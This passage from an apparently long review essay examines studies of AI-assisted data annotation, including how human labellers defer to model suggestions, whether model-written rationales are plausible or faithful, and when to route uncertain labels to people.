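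A suggestion can also change someone's mind for a good reason, but a count of changed labels doesn't distinguish this from deference. In *When Models Disagree* (2026), an annotator and four models labelled public comments on a policy proposal, then saw one another's labels and could revise their own. The annotator first wrote that the proposal would improve the health of less affluent people. After reading a passage one model had quoted, the annotator decided this was too narrow and changed it to the health of the population.

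The published averages fit either explanation, but Schroeder and colleagues could test them with the labels they already have, by scoring each model against the labels that people reviewed with the other model's suggestions. GPT-4 and Llama often disagree, with an F1 of 0.62 between them. If suggestions help people find labels that really apply, the two reviewed sets should be similar, and GPT-4 should score nearly as well on the Llama-assisted set as on its own. If people mostly accept whatever they see, GPT-4 should score much lower on the Llama-assisted set. Community workers had also labelled quotes from the New York conversations, and comparing the reviewed sets with their labels would show which group of crowdworkers came closer to the people who wrote the codebook.

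For some purposes, though, the change is harmful even if each new label is defensible. A study of how differently readers interpret a text needs their separate readings. Measuring how well a model matches people requires labels that the model hasn't influenced.

### Do experts resist suggestions better?

Crowdworkers paid by the task may be unusually willing to accept suggestions, but two smaller studies found the same tendency in people who knew the subject.

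Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, asked four policy experts to analyse interviews about AI policy in India. In the study's second part, the experts assigned 20 agreed topics to the paragraphs of four new interviews. One expert labelled each interview without seeing GPT-4's labels, and a different expert reviewed GPT-4's labels for it. The average kappa between expert and model was 0.44 for the blind labels and 0.72 for the reviewed ones. Kappa was higher with review in all four interviews, by between 0.09 and 0.48. The team's significance test gives a very small p-value, but it treats about 176 paragraphs as independent even though they come from four interviews and four people. If each interview were equally likely to go either way, kappa would be higher with review in all four one time in 16.

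Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, adapted the design for six analysts of school improvement plans from Missouri. They added a condition in which the suggestions came with a warning about anchoring and an instruction to be sceptical. The next table shows how much deference would produce each rise, calculated with the formula from the section on agreement.

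| Comparison | Blind agreement with model | Reviewed agreement with model | Deference rate that would explain the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Akter and colleagues, no warning | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Akter and colleagues, warning | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.37 |

These rates are near the one that fits the crowdworkers' labels. They are based on the assumption that deference was the only cause, so they are too high if some suggestions reminded or persuaded people. They are also rough because the studies are small. But they show no sign that expertise protects against anchoring on subjective labels, and the warning made little difference.

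Akter and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the analysts weren't relying too much on the model, because none of the 13 topics became significantly more or less common when analysts saw suggestions. This test is too weak to support that conclusion. Without suggestions, analysts found academic goals in about 35 per cent of the passages. With suggestions, that share fell by an estimated 5 points, with a standard error of 8, so the true change could be anything from a fall of about 21 points to a rise of about 10. The test also compares only totals, which can stay almost the same when many individual labels change. It also showed no significant difference between people working alone and the model working alone, although their agreement on individual passages was only 0.55.

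The two studies found different effects on speed. The policy experts read 96 words a minute when labelling blind and 225 with suggestions, not counting one expert who was slowed by interruptions. The school analysts worked at 74 words a minute without suggestions, 71 with them, and 90 with suggestions and a warning. They always worked through the conditions in that order, so practice may explain the last figure. A separate analysis found no significant reduction in the time they spent drawing up topics.

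Suggestions also affected which topics people thought of. Both groups of experts had to list topics before assigning them. The two policy experts who worked without a model agreed on 27 topics, and the two who saw GPT-4's list of 22 agreed on 12. Among the school analysts, the pair working alone listed 15 topics, the pair with suggestions listed 8, and the pair with suggestions and a warning listed 11. With only two people in each group, these differences could come from the individuals rather than the suggestions. But in both studies, the final agreed list contained five topics missing from the model's list. One was policing and surveillance, which the policy experts insisted on keeping although it came up in only about 6 or 7 per cent of the interview material. If a model drafts the categories for labelling reasoning steps, it may leave out rare but important ones.

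### Why did hiding the labels matter so little in the Polish study?

In the small comparison from the first section, Langner and colleagues found that hiding the model's emotion labels lowered agreement only slightly but raised annotation time by about half. Several features of the comparison could explain this result without contradicting the larger experiment.

The annotators always reviewed the model's labels first and worked blind afterwards. By then they had seen 960 of the model's decisions (24 labels on each of 40 texts) and may have learned how it used words such as "ironic". Asking half of the annotators to start blind would have removed this problem. Schroeder's control group had never seen a suggestion.

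The measure of agreement could also have hidden a larger change. Langner and colleagues give a range of 70 to 80 per cent for the reviewed labels and no figure for the blind ones, and they don't name the measure. As the kappa example in the first section showed, raw agreement is not very informative for rare labels. In the New York data, GPT-4 and the control group disagreed about "basing decisions on data" on 14 of 200 quotes, so their raw agreement was 93 per cent. With suggestions, the disagreements fell to 7 and raw agreement rose only to 96.5 per cent, but the F1 for the theme more than doubled.

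The annotators may also have agreed with the model more from the start. Several of the labels, such as "understandable" and "trustworthy", probably fit most of the texts, and a suggestion changes nothing if the annotator would have chosen that label anyway. Finally, Langner and colleagues compared individuals, so no vote could magnify small shifts.

The difference in time is easier to explain. A reviewer of the Polish texts only had to change the labels that seemed wrong, while a blind annotator had to fill in all 24. In New York, the annotators answered the same questions whether or not they saw suggestions, and suggestions gave them more to read. The Polish annotators were slower in the blind phase even though they had already practised, so the drafts probably saved them time.

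The agreement scores probably come mainly from reviewed labels, because the team went back to showing annotators the model's labels. The model's agreement with the two annotators was 0.82 and 0.80, calculated with the same formula as F1. These scores are close to GPT-4's 0.79 on reviewed New York labels, where its blind score was 0.47. The Polish model's blind score may well be much higher than 0.47, but the paper doesn't report it.

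### Poor drafts and trained linguists

Drafts look better in an experiment with FrameNet, a project that labels words with the scene, or "frame", they bring to mind. "Buy" and "sell" can describe the same transaction from two points of view, so they belong to different frames, and a word in context may fit more than one. In *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (Belcavello, Matos and colleagues, 2025), five trained annotators labelled 311 sentences of Brazilian television news, first from scratch and later by correcting drafts. In the second round, each annotator received sentences that a colleague had labelled in the first.

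The drafts came from LOME, a program that Belcavello and colleagues trained specifically to label frames, using 18,170 annotated sentences. LOME builds on XLM-R, an older language model that encodes text but doesn't generate it. The paper's title mentions LLM assistance, but LOME is not a chat model like GPT-4.

| Average | From scratch | Drafts alone | Corrected drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled words or expressions per document | 129 | 126 | 160 |
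| Different frames per document | 67.9 | 52.7 | 80.9 |
| Required parts of the frame labelled | 95.8% | 34.2% | 90.7% |
| Minutes per sentence | 15.0 | not given | 13.0 |

Belcavello and colleagues conclude that drafts increase coverage and diversity and preserve human judgment. The evidence for greater coverage is fairly good, but a few documents account for much of the increase in frames. In one of them, the person working from scratch labelled only 3 sentences, while the person correcting drafts labelled 20. Without that document, the increase in the number of different frames falls from 19 to 11 per cent. The saving of two minutes per sentence is also uncertain, since correcting drafts was slower than starting from scratch in 7 of the 12 documents.

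"Diversity" here means the number of different frames in a document, not disagreement between readers, and it rose partly because people labelled more words. Only one person labelled each sentence in each round, so the study can't show whether drafts made annotators more alike. On a measure of similarity in meaning, the corrected labels were slightly closer to the drafts (0.78) than to the labels made from scratch (0.75). A different person made the labels from scratch, so some of the difference between those and the corrected labels is ordinary variation between two people.

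The annotators left only 7 per cent of the drafts unchanged, edited 65 per cent and deleted 20 per cent. But most drafts lacked parts the guidelines require, so a trained annotator could see at once that they needed work. GPT-4's themes for the New York quotes were plausible and complete, so people had no such reason to look again. Better drafts may therefore leave less of the annotators' own judgment in the labels.

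### A test of whether disagreement survives

Measuring how drafts affect variation between annotators requires a study in which several people label the same item, with and without drafts. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo ran such a study with 18 volunteers in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* The volunteers divided videos into events and labelled each event as normal or abnormal, a choice that often depends on context. Each person labelled five videos with drafts and five without, and half started with the drafts. Drafts cut the average time by 23 per cent and made annotators more consistent with one another. Agreement with a "human consensus" was about the same in both conditions.

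According to an earlier version of the paper, *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage* (2025), the consensus for each video was the majority view of six people, three of whom had seen the drafts. If the drafts shifted those three people's labels, they also shifted the consensus, which makes the effect harder to detect. It would be fairer to compare the assisted group with a consensus of only the three annotators who hadn't seen the drafts, and to compare each of those three with the other two. The rise in consistency doesn't depend on the consensus, and it is what we would expect if drafts reduce variation. The team thinks the drafts mainly standardised where people placed the boundaries between events. That may be welcome if the exact boundary is arbitrary, but not if the aim is to learn where different people think an event begins.

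## Can a model write the explanation that a person approves?

The labels discussed so far come from a list, so a checker who disagrees with a draft can pick another entry. Rationales don't come from a list, and one label can have many good explanations, so it isn't obvious what a checker confirms by approving a model's version.

Most research on this question uses natural language inference. An annotator reads one sentence, the premise, and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, is true (entailment), false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral).

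### One label, two reasons

*Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023) describes an item in which somebody gets sick of winter because everything looks dead, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." Two annotators called this a contradiction. One pointed out that the speaker was talking about winter, not summer. The other reasoned that somebody who hates winter for its dead plants probably loves summer, when everything is alive.

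Suppose a model drafts a rationale for the second annotator's label: "The speaker is tired of winter, not summer, so the statement is false." A checker could approve three different things:

- **Plausibility:** the rationale describes the sentences correctly and makes sense. This one does, since the speaker complains about winter.
- **Support:** the rationale gives a reason for this label and not for another. This one does, if both sentences are about the same complaint.
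- **Faithfulness:** the rationale states the reason that led to the label. This one doesn't, because the second annotator relied on a guess about how the speaker feels about summer.

The difference matters when the item changes. If the speaker hated winter because of the heating bills, the first annotator's reason would still lead to "contradiction", but the second annotator's reason would no longer apply. A dataset that recorded the model's rationale for both annotators would be a poor guide to the second one's next label.

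Anyone can judge plausibility and support by reading the text. Only the second annotator can say whether the rationale is faithful, and even that annotator may misremember. Researchers also ask whether a model's rationale is faithful to the process that produced the model's own label, which they can test only by experimenting on the model. This question doesn't arise when a person chose the label and the model wrote only the rationale.

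### Explanations from the people who chose the labels

Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe's dataset, LiveNLI, contains 1,415 explanations for 122 items, with at least ten per item. The 48 annotators, all native English speakers, chose one or more labels and explained their own choices. Older datasets often collected explanations differently. For e-SNLI, annotators received the label that the dataset treated as correct and explained why it was right. Such explanations show that people can argue for a given label, which is also what researchers ask of a model, but they don't show how anyone reached that label.

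Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe found that for 16 of the 122 items (13 per cent), some annotators chose the same label for very different reasons. Explanations counted as different if they focused on different parts of the sentences or made different assumptions. The team had picked 110 of the 122 items because earlier annotators had disagreed about their labels, so the rate may be lower for ordinary items.

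The other 12 were items on which all five earlier annotators had agreed, and the team had meant to use them to catch careless workers. But annotators gave these items different labels too, with sensible explanations. In one item, the premise is that a museum displays some wax models, and the hypothesis is that thousands of people come to see them. The earlier annotators had all answered "neutral", but in the new data "entailment" received 23 per cent of the weight. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, quotes an annotator who argued that museums generally attract many visitors.

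The explanations also helped separate human label variation from mistakes. Six responses, on three items, showed that the annotator had misread a sentence. From the labels alone, these mistakes would have looked like ordinary disagreement.

The team then had GPT-3 predict labels and explain them, and one researcher judged the explanations for 35 items. About 76 per cent were plausible and 81 per cent supported the label, but only about 60 per cent did both. If the same explanations had failed both tests, the last figure would be close to 76. So an explanation that passes one test can fail the other, and a checker who gives a single verdict may have applied only one of them. Fewer than 11 per cent of the explanations added any new information. GPT-3 is long out of date, so we can infer little about current models from these rates, but plausibility and support for the label are still separate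 tests.

### Can model explanations stand in for human ones?

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *A Rose by Any Other Name*, tested whether model-written explanations could replace human ones for one particular purpose, which was to estimate how a large group of people would label an item. They used 341 items for which four experts had given labels and explanations and 100 crowdworkers had given labels. The procedure has four steps:

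1. A model lists every explanation it can find for why the hypothesis would be true, why it would be false and why it would be undetermined.
2. The researchers pick explanations to match the experts' labels. If three experts chose entailment and one chose neutral, they take three explanations for entailment and one for neutral.
3. The model sees the item as a multiple-choice question, with the explanations as comments that each end by naming a label. The researchers read off the probability that the model gives to each option as the first word of its answer, and average over different orders of the options and comments.
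4. They compare these probabilities with the crowdworkers' labels.

The third step comes from Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing the Big through the Small*, who had used only human explanations.

One of the measures, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It gives the number of votes out of 100 that would have to move to make them equal. If 65 people choose contradiction and 35 neutral, and the model estimates 50 for contradiction, 40 for neutral and 10 for entailment, the differences are 15, 5 and 10, so 15 votes would have to move. The table gives the average for each condition. An estimate that always splits the votes equally would be off by 35.0 on average.

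| Comments shown to the model | Llama 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 28.9 |
| Experts' labels and explanations | 26.9 | 22.3 |
| Experts' labels, model explanations | 26.6 | 22.6 |
| One model explanation for each possible label | 31.0 | 27.5 |
| Experts' labels, model explanations of other items | 29.6 | not tested |

With GPT-4o, the experts' explanations brought the estimate 6.6 votes closer to the crowd, and the model's own brought it 6.3 votes closer. This is good evidence that model explanations can replace human ones for this purpose. The Llama 3 result is weaker evidence, since human explanations improved its estimate by only 1.5 votes, which left little improvement for a substitute to match. The last row shows that the explanations have to be about the right item. The row above it shows that the human labels matter too, because without them Llama 3 did worse than with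 no comments.

It is less clear how much the explanations add to the labels. When Chen, Wang and colleagues showed Llama 3 the experts' explanations without the closing labels, its estimate was off by 28.1 votes. Naming the labels as well reduced the error to 26.6. None of their three prompts gave the labels alone, which would have shown how much the explanations added.

A project that already has a few human labels per item could therefore avoid paying people to write explanations if it only needs to know how opinions are divided. The experiment doesn't test whether anyone had the reasons the model wrote, and its measure could hardly detect the difference. In the winter example, both explanations end in "contradiction" and shift the estimate in the same direction, so swapping them might change nothing.

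Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the measure doesn't reflect human approval either. One annotator read 1,581 of Llama 3's explanations for 100 items and judged whether each one described the sentences accurately and gave relevant support for a reasonable label. The researchers then replaced human explanations with either approved or rejected ones. The estimates were off by 27.4 votes with approved explanations and by 27.1 to 27.3 with rejected ones, compared with 27.5 for human explanations only. Chen, Peng and colleagues suggest that the rejected explanations helped because they were more varied. With one annotator and gaps this small, the safer conclusion is only that approval made no visible difference, so a good score on this task isn't evidence that people would accept the explanations.

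### Generating many and keeping the best

In a generate-then-filter pipeline, a model writes several explanations, people accept or reject them, and a second model learns from those decisions to pick ones that people would approve. *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2021) describes an early version built with GPT-3. It argues that having people accept or reject explanations is cheaper than having them write explanations, and that several people's verdicts are easy to combine.

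GPT-3 received the correct answer to each question and explained it. All three crowdworkers accepted its most likely explanation for 46.3 per cent of common-sense questions and 31.5 per cent of inference items. The team then had it write four more explanations per item. The table shows how often each way of choosing among the five yielded an explanation that all three crowdworkers accepted.

| Method of choosing | Common-sense questions | Inference items |
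|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.6% | 14.7% |
| Filter that sees only the explanation | 47.3% | 30.9% |
| GPT-3's own probabilities | 52.0% | 32.0% |
| Filter that also sees the question and answer | 59.9% | 38.7% |
| A perfect choice | 82.0% | 52.4% |

A filter without access to the question achieved 57 per cent of the full filter's improvement over a random choice for common-sense questions, and 68 per cent for inference. That filter had no way to test whether an explanation supported the answer, so much of what people approved must have been visible in the explanation's wording alone. The crowdworkers' ratings are consistent with this, since acceptability correlated more strongly with good grammar (0.31) than with support for the label (0.22), and hardly at all with new information (0.05).

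Approval also depended on whether people agreed with the answer. In pilot studies, raters were biased against explanations of labels they thought were wrong. The team found this bias hard to avoid, so they always gave GPT-3 the correct label. GPT-3 could explain answers it hadn't chosen as well as those it had. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore warned against using such explanations in real applications, where people might trust them too much.

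Newer models can also write an explanation for almost any label, so a convincing rationale is weak evidence that the label is right. In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) prompted four Llama and Qwen models to explain each possible label for 500 inference items, with the option to decline if a label couldn't be justified. Three of the models explained all three labels for essentially every item, and the fourth explained an average of 2.87. Human experts had explained an average of 1.76.

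The models then scored their own explanations from 0 to 1. The averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.85 when the models saw one explanation at a time, and from 0.50 to 0.73 when they saw all their explanations for the item together. An argument for "neutral" looks less convincing next to a good argument for "contradiction", so a human checker who sees only one draft may also find it more convincing than they would if they saw the alternatives.

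In the mildest setting, the models discarded 16.8 per cent of their explanations on average. The human experts had also reviewed their own explanations in a second round, and discarded 11.4 per cent. If experts discard about one in nine of their own explanations, a project shouldn't expect them to accept every good draft from a model.

Some recent filters match human verdicts well. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), a model judged whether rationales about persuasive images were grounded. It accepted 247, and a majority of human raters accepted 238 of those. It rejected another 33 that the majority accepted, so it kept about 88 per cent of the rationales that people approved. The paper estimates the cost per rationale at 60 cents for three human raters and 1.7 cents for GPT-6-astra. A grounded rationale can still give the wrong reason why an image persuades people, so a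 filter like this covers only part of what a checker might want to verify.

Law seems harder. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared several older models with a legal expert at judging whether passages from human rights rulings supported the outcome and were sufficient to explain it. Agreement was at best fair, with kappas between 0.2 and 0.4, and these figures are unreliable because they come from only 30 documents. The expert judged both questions consistently across rationales for the same case, but the models often didn't.

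### What acceptance and edit rates measure

Acceptance rates for model explanations vary widely, partly because checkers have different information. *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (2026) reports a low rate: people with three to five years of programming experience rejected 1,217 (69.3 per cent) of 1,756 explanations that models had written for software bugs. Two people checked each explanation separately, and a third joined the discussion if they disagreed or were unsure.

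These checkers saw the faulty program, the developer's repair and details such as the bug report, so they could compare each explanation with the actual fault. They took about six minutes per explanation. A crowdworker who reads a fluent paragraph about a common-sense question has far less to check it against. A high acceptance rate therefore means little unless we know what the checkers could have used to identify a bad draft.

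At the other extreme, the physicians who adapted a medical benchmark for Japan in *JHealthBench-L* (2026) kept most of a model's text. They were reviewing grading criteria rather than rationales, but the task is similar. They adopted the model's proposal for 831 criteria (80.7 per cent), rewrote 45 (4.4 per cent) and kept a plain translation for the rest. Two other physicians then flagged 5.0 per cent of the adopted proposals, 6.7 per cent of the rewrites and 14.1 per cent of the plain translations. The drafts were clearly useful compared with translation alone. The comparison with rewriting is much weaker, because 6.7 per cent of 45 is only three criteria and the physicians probably rewrote the difficult ones.

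A low edit rate can also mean that people avoid editing because it is hard work. For *HelpSteer3* (2025), a collection of human feedback on model answers, one group wrote feedback and another edited the answers to match it. When the editors disagreed with the feedback, the research team usually found that the feedback was right. The team thinks editors save effort by not recognising problems that would require a major rewrite. This fits the emissions experiment, in which people who had to supply corrections rejected fewer drafts.

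The content of the edits matters as much as their number. For the hateful-meme dataset in *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (2026), GPT-4o receives a post and its category and drafts a rationale of at most 30 words, in short phrases that each name an action and its object. People then correct the verbs, clarify the objects and fix the length and format, using guidance on who a meme attacks and how. These edits can make the rationale more accurate and help it support the category. But GPT-4o writes the rationale after the category is fixed, so the text can't record why an annotator first found the meme hateful.

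Experts sometimes add knowledge that the draft lacks. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors answered 144 questions about cataract surgery by writing from scratch, editing a model's draft or telling the model what to change. The drafts were generally accurate, and many of the doctors' edits adapted them to local practice and patients' expectations. Giving instructions took less effort than editing directly but introduced errors. In *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), people corrected a model's clarifications of arguments that citizens had submitted to a public consultation. The corrected versions were closer to the citizens' wording than the drafts were, which suggests that the model had changed more than the task required.

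Both groups could return to something outside the draft, either their own practice or the citizen's text. An annotator who sees a rationale before forming a view has no earlier reasoning of their own to return to.

Having the person write first avoids that problem. In *Multimodal UNcommonsense* (2026), people explained how an unusual outcome could follow from a picture, and GPT-4o then rewrote their explanations to make the logic clearer. On a five-point scale for specificity, the human explanations averaged 2.29, the model's own 3.46 and the rewritten ones 3.63. If the original writer also approves the rewritten explanation, it has a good chance of being plausible, clear and faithful. The writer would have to check that the model hadn't replaced a weak reason with a better one.

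### Do model explanations cover fewer reasons?

Zuo and colleagues compared pairs of explanations for the same label. Pairs written by human experts scored 0.53 for similarity in meaning, and pairs written by the same model scored between 0.53 and 0.60. Three of the four models repeated fewer three-word sequences than the experts did, so they varied the wording more than the experts but the content slightly less.

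In *A Rose by Any Other Name*, the human explanations were also the most varied. Their average similarity, across measures of wording, grammar and meaning, was 0.43. It rose to about 0.47 when approved model explanations replaced some of them, and to 0.46 when rejected ones did. Selecting approved explanations may therefore reduce variety slightly more than using rejected ones, although this comparison depends on one annotator's taste.

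These losses are small, but text similarity is a poor measure of how many different reasons a collection contains. The two explanations for the winter item both mention winter, summer and the speaker's dislike, so they could easily score as similar. A more informative test would use the 16 items on which LiveNLI annotators chose the same label for different reasons, and count how many of those reasons a current model finds. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe looked at this informally with GPT-3. For one item, about a commentator with many supporters, both of GPT-3's explanations dealt with whether "most" commentators means a large number, but people had also disagreed about why the commentators supported him.

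People don't always agree on reasons. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) lists agreement for two hate-speech datasets in which annotators highlighted the words behind their labels. Krippendorff's alpha in the English dataset was 0.42 for labels and 0.49 for highlighted words. In the Portuguese dataset, it was 0.75 for labels and 0.62 for words. Agreement on labels therefore doesn't reliably indicate agreement on reasons. A shared draft could hide disagreement about reasons, as it could with labels.

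*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* aims to train a model to explain as a particular annotator would. It measures features such as sentence length, vocabulary, negation and direct quotation, and treats their combined score as a diagnostic tool, not a validated scale. A model could match the annotator on all of these features and still give a reason the annotator never considered.

### Does training on model rationales help?

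A rationale might be useful for training even if nobody reasoned that way. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, tested this on 18 datasets, from maths problems to sentiment analysis. For each dataset, GPT-3.5 wrote rationales for 20,000 training examples, and the team kept only those that led to the correct answer. They trained one copy of Llama 2 on questions, rationales and answers, and another on questions and answers alone.

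Rationales lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 datasets but raised it by more than 40 percentage points on each of the four maths datasets. The gains were largest on difficult tasks, where the model trained on answers alone did badly. Zhu and colleagues fit a line to this relationship, but the printed formula has a plus sign where the trend they describe needs a minus. With the minus, the formula predicts no benefit once the answer-only model gets about 84 per cent of questions right.

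Rationales also improved calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, on 12 of the 18 datasets. On the five datasets that improved most, training with rationales instead of answers alone reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 51 percentage points to 6. A team that needs to know when a model's confidence is low might therefore accept a small loss of accuracy.

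The pattern held when the team used stronger models to write the rationales for six of the datasets, so poor writing by GPT-3.5 is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the study compares model-written rationales only with having no rationale, so it can't show whether human-written ones would have done better.

*Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (2025) makes that comparison on two inference datasets by giving classifiers the explanations along with the text. Human explanations generally improved the classifiers more than model-written ones did, especially on e-SNLI. This advantage may not reflect better reasoning. The e-SNLI annotators knew the correct label and often followed simple templates, so a classifier may be able to infer the label from the phrasing.

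For long reasoning traces, human authorship gave no such advantage. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) trained a model on human-written solutions that other models had edited to add habits like those of reasoning models. The edits helped slightly, but the trained model only matched a baseline without long reasoning. The researchers think the editing made the solutions more consistent in structure without teaching the model to reason at length.

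Explanations can also help indirectly, by identifying labels to remove from the training data. Zuo and colleagues started with the experts' inference labels and removed those whose explanations the experts no longer accepted on second reading. This lowered a trained model's F1 in predicting the labels of 100 crowdworkers from 0.62 to 0.61. Removing the labels whose explanations a model had rejected raised it to between 0.63 and 0.68. But the same removals made predictions of the whole distribution of labels worse in 11 of 12 settings. The filtered data helped the trained model pick the most common labels, but not predict how people would divide.

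## Which labels should people check, and what should they be shown?

If a model drafts half a million step labels, people can check only some of them. Routing sends a label to a person when there are signs the draft may be wrong, such as low confidence or disagreement between two models. The other drafts enter the dataset unchecked.

If people's labels replace the drafts on the items they receive, the benefit is easy to calculate:

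gain in accuracy = share of items sent to people × (people's accuracy on those items − the model's accuracy on them)

People who are less accurate than a model overall can still improve its labels if a filter finds the items on which they are more accurate. Suppose a model labels 90 per cent of 1,000 steps correctly and people would label 85 per cent correctly. Having people relabel every step would lower accuracy by 5 points. But if a filter picked out 200 steps on which the model is right 60 per cent of the time and people 75 per cent, having people relabel only those would raise accuracy by 0.2 × 0.15, or 3 points, to 93 per cent.

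### A verifier that reads the explanation

*Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes an early filter of this kind. A language model labels each text and explains its choice. A second, trained model, the verifier, then scores the label, and people relabel the items with the lowest scores.

The verifier uses 150 features, according to a summary by Megagon Labs, a research lab that took part in the study. Seventy describe the text, including its readability and coherence. Seven describe the label, including the probability the model gave it. The other 73 describe the explanation, including whether it has enough information to support the label. Among the 100, 200 or 300 lowest-scoring items, the verifier was better at finding wrong labels than a filter that used only the model's probabilities. The text and the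 explanation therefore help identify errors that the probabilities alone don't reveal.

The team also tested what to show the people who relabel. One group saw only the text, another saw the text and the model's label, and a third saw the text, the label and the explanation. On natural language inference, people were most accurate when they saw both the label and the explanation. On stance detection, which asks whether a text supports or opposes something, the three groups didn't differ significantly.

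The inference result combines two opposite effects. Model output made people more accurate when the label was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and adding the explanation didn't reduce the harm from a wrong label. A display that helps on the whole dataset may therefore make people less accurate on the steps routed to them, because a good filter selects a larger share of wrong drafts. In the example above, one draft in ten is wrong across all 1,000 steps, but two in five are wrong among the 200 doubtful ones.

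### Routing by confidence in a fact-checking study

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) studied which labels people should check together with what they should be shown. They had a model and people judge whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users were accurate. Three trained fact-checkers from a separate pool judged each sentence to provide the gold labels.

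The model was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained for fact-checking. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The team ran it 50 times on every sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs, which left an average of about 33 per sentence. The most common verdict became the model's label, and its share of the remaining outputs became the confidence. For example, if 20 of 33 outputs called a sentence accurate, the label was "accurate" and the confidence was 0.61.

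The 280 sentences with a confidence of 0.62 or less, about 15 per cent of the total, went to people. In the first experiment, 475 crowdworkers labelled sentences without seeing any model output, and the team took a majority vote of about five or six ratings per sentence. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Accuracy | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 with low confidence | The other 1,638 |
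|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 87.7% | 60.5% | 92% |
| Majority of crowdworkers | 80.6% | 71.3% | 82% |

The gain is (0.713 − 0.605) × 280 / 1,918, or about 1.6 points. This raises accuracy from 87.7 to 89.3 per cent and means people corrected about 30 more sentences than they spoiled. An appendix gives the crowdworkers' accuracy on all sentences as 84.7 per cent instead of 80.6, but that doesn't change the gain, which depends only on those 280 sentences.

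Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain would probably be slightly smaller on new data. But a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the model alone, so the improvement didn't depend on choosing an exact threshold.

The model mislabelled about 236 sentences, but only about 111 of those were among the 280 that people checked. Even perfect human labels on the 280 would therefore have left the other 125 errors in place and brought accuracy only to 93.5 per cent. Sending more sentences to the crowdworkers wouldn't have solved this. On the 1,638 sentences where the model was more confident, they were about ten points less accurate than the model (or five, using the appendix's figure), so replacing its labels with theirs would have added more errors than it removed.

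### Showing the evidence, the reasoning or the verdict

The team then tested whether the model could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. Ten new groups, averaging 72 people each, labelled sentences with different parts of the model's output on the screen:

- search results, meaning the queries and the pages they found
- evidence, meaning quotations that the model had selected from those pages
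- reasoning about each claim
- judgments, meaning the verdict on each claim or on the whole sentence
- the model's confidence

One group saw nothing, and another saw two complete outputs supporting opposite verdicts. The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences for three of the groups. The 45 per cent is calculated from the other figures in its row and the model's accuracy.

| What raters saw | Model right | Model wrong | All 280 |
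|---|---|---|---|
| No model output | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and judgments | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Showing raters the evidence alone helped when the model was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the model's reasoning and judgments helped more when the model was right, but when it was wrong, it lowered raters' scores by about 16 points compared with working alone. The team calls this over-reliance, and it happened even though the raters had read several warnings that the output could be misleading.

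The better display also depends on which items are routed to people. Compared with evidence alone, the fuller display gains about 7 points when the model is right and loses about 19 when it is wrong. If these effects stayed the same, the fuller display would be better only if the model was right on more than about 74 per cent of the items shown. The model is right on 87.7 per cent of the whole dataset but only 60.5 per cent of the 280. Jain and colleagues did find that some fuller displays worked better than evidence alone on sentences with higher confidence.

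Raters who saw a verdict together with the model's low confidence in it still did worse than unassisted raters when the verdict was wrong. In a further experiment, raters earned a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they reached 80 per cent accuracy. The bonus didn't help much, and those who saw the model's reasoning and judgments still did much worse than unassisted raters when the model was wrong.

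These results give good grounds for hiding the verdict when a model is often wrong. The harm from showing it was large and appeared again in the bonus experiment. The evidence that quotations help is weaker. Of the nine displays compared with unassisted rating, only quotations raised overall accuracy significantly (p = 0.023). If no display had any effect and the nine tests were independent, at least one result that strong would occur about 19 per cent of the time. In the bonus experiment, raters who saw quotations scored 72.4 per cent and unassisted raters 68.9 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain. Every display, including quotations, also made raters slower.

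### When raters gain practice

To get enough ratings for a majority vote, the team repeated the evidence experiment and let people from all the earlier experiments take part. The majority labels were right on 84.5 per cent of the 280 sentences. Combining these with the model's labels for the other sentences gave 91.3 per cent accuracy overall, compared with 89.3 per cent for the original unassisted labels.

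That two-point rise mixes the effect of evidence with the effect of practice. In a third wave of experiments with the same pool of workers, the accuracy of individual labels from unassisted raters had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent on the full set. On the 280 sentences it was 74.1 per cent, one point below the 75.1 per cent that individuals had scored with evidence in the repeated experiment. Combined accuracy in the third wave was 90.3 per cent without evidence and 90.5 per cent with it. Most of the earlier gain may therefore have come from practice, although the third wave also had fewer ratings per sentence, which makes a majority vote less accurate.

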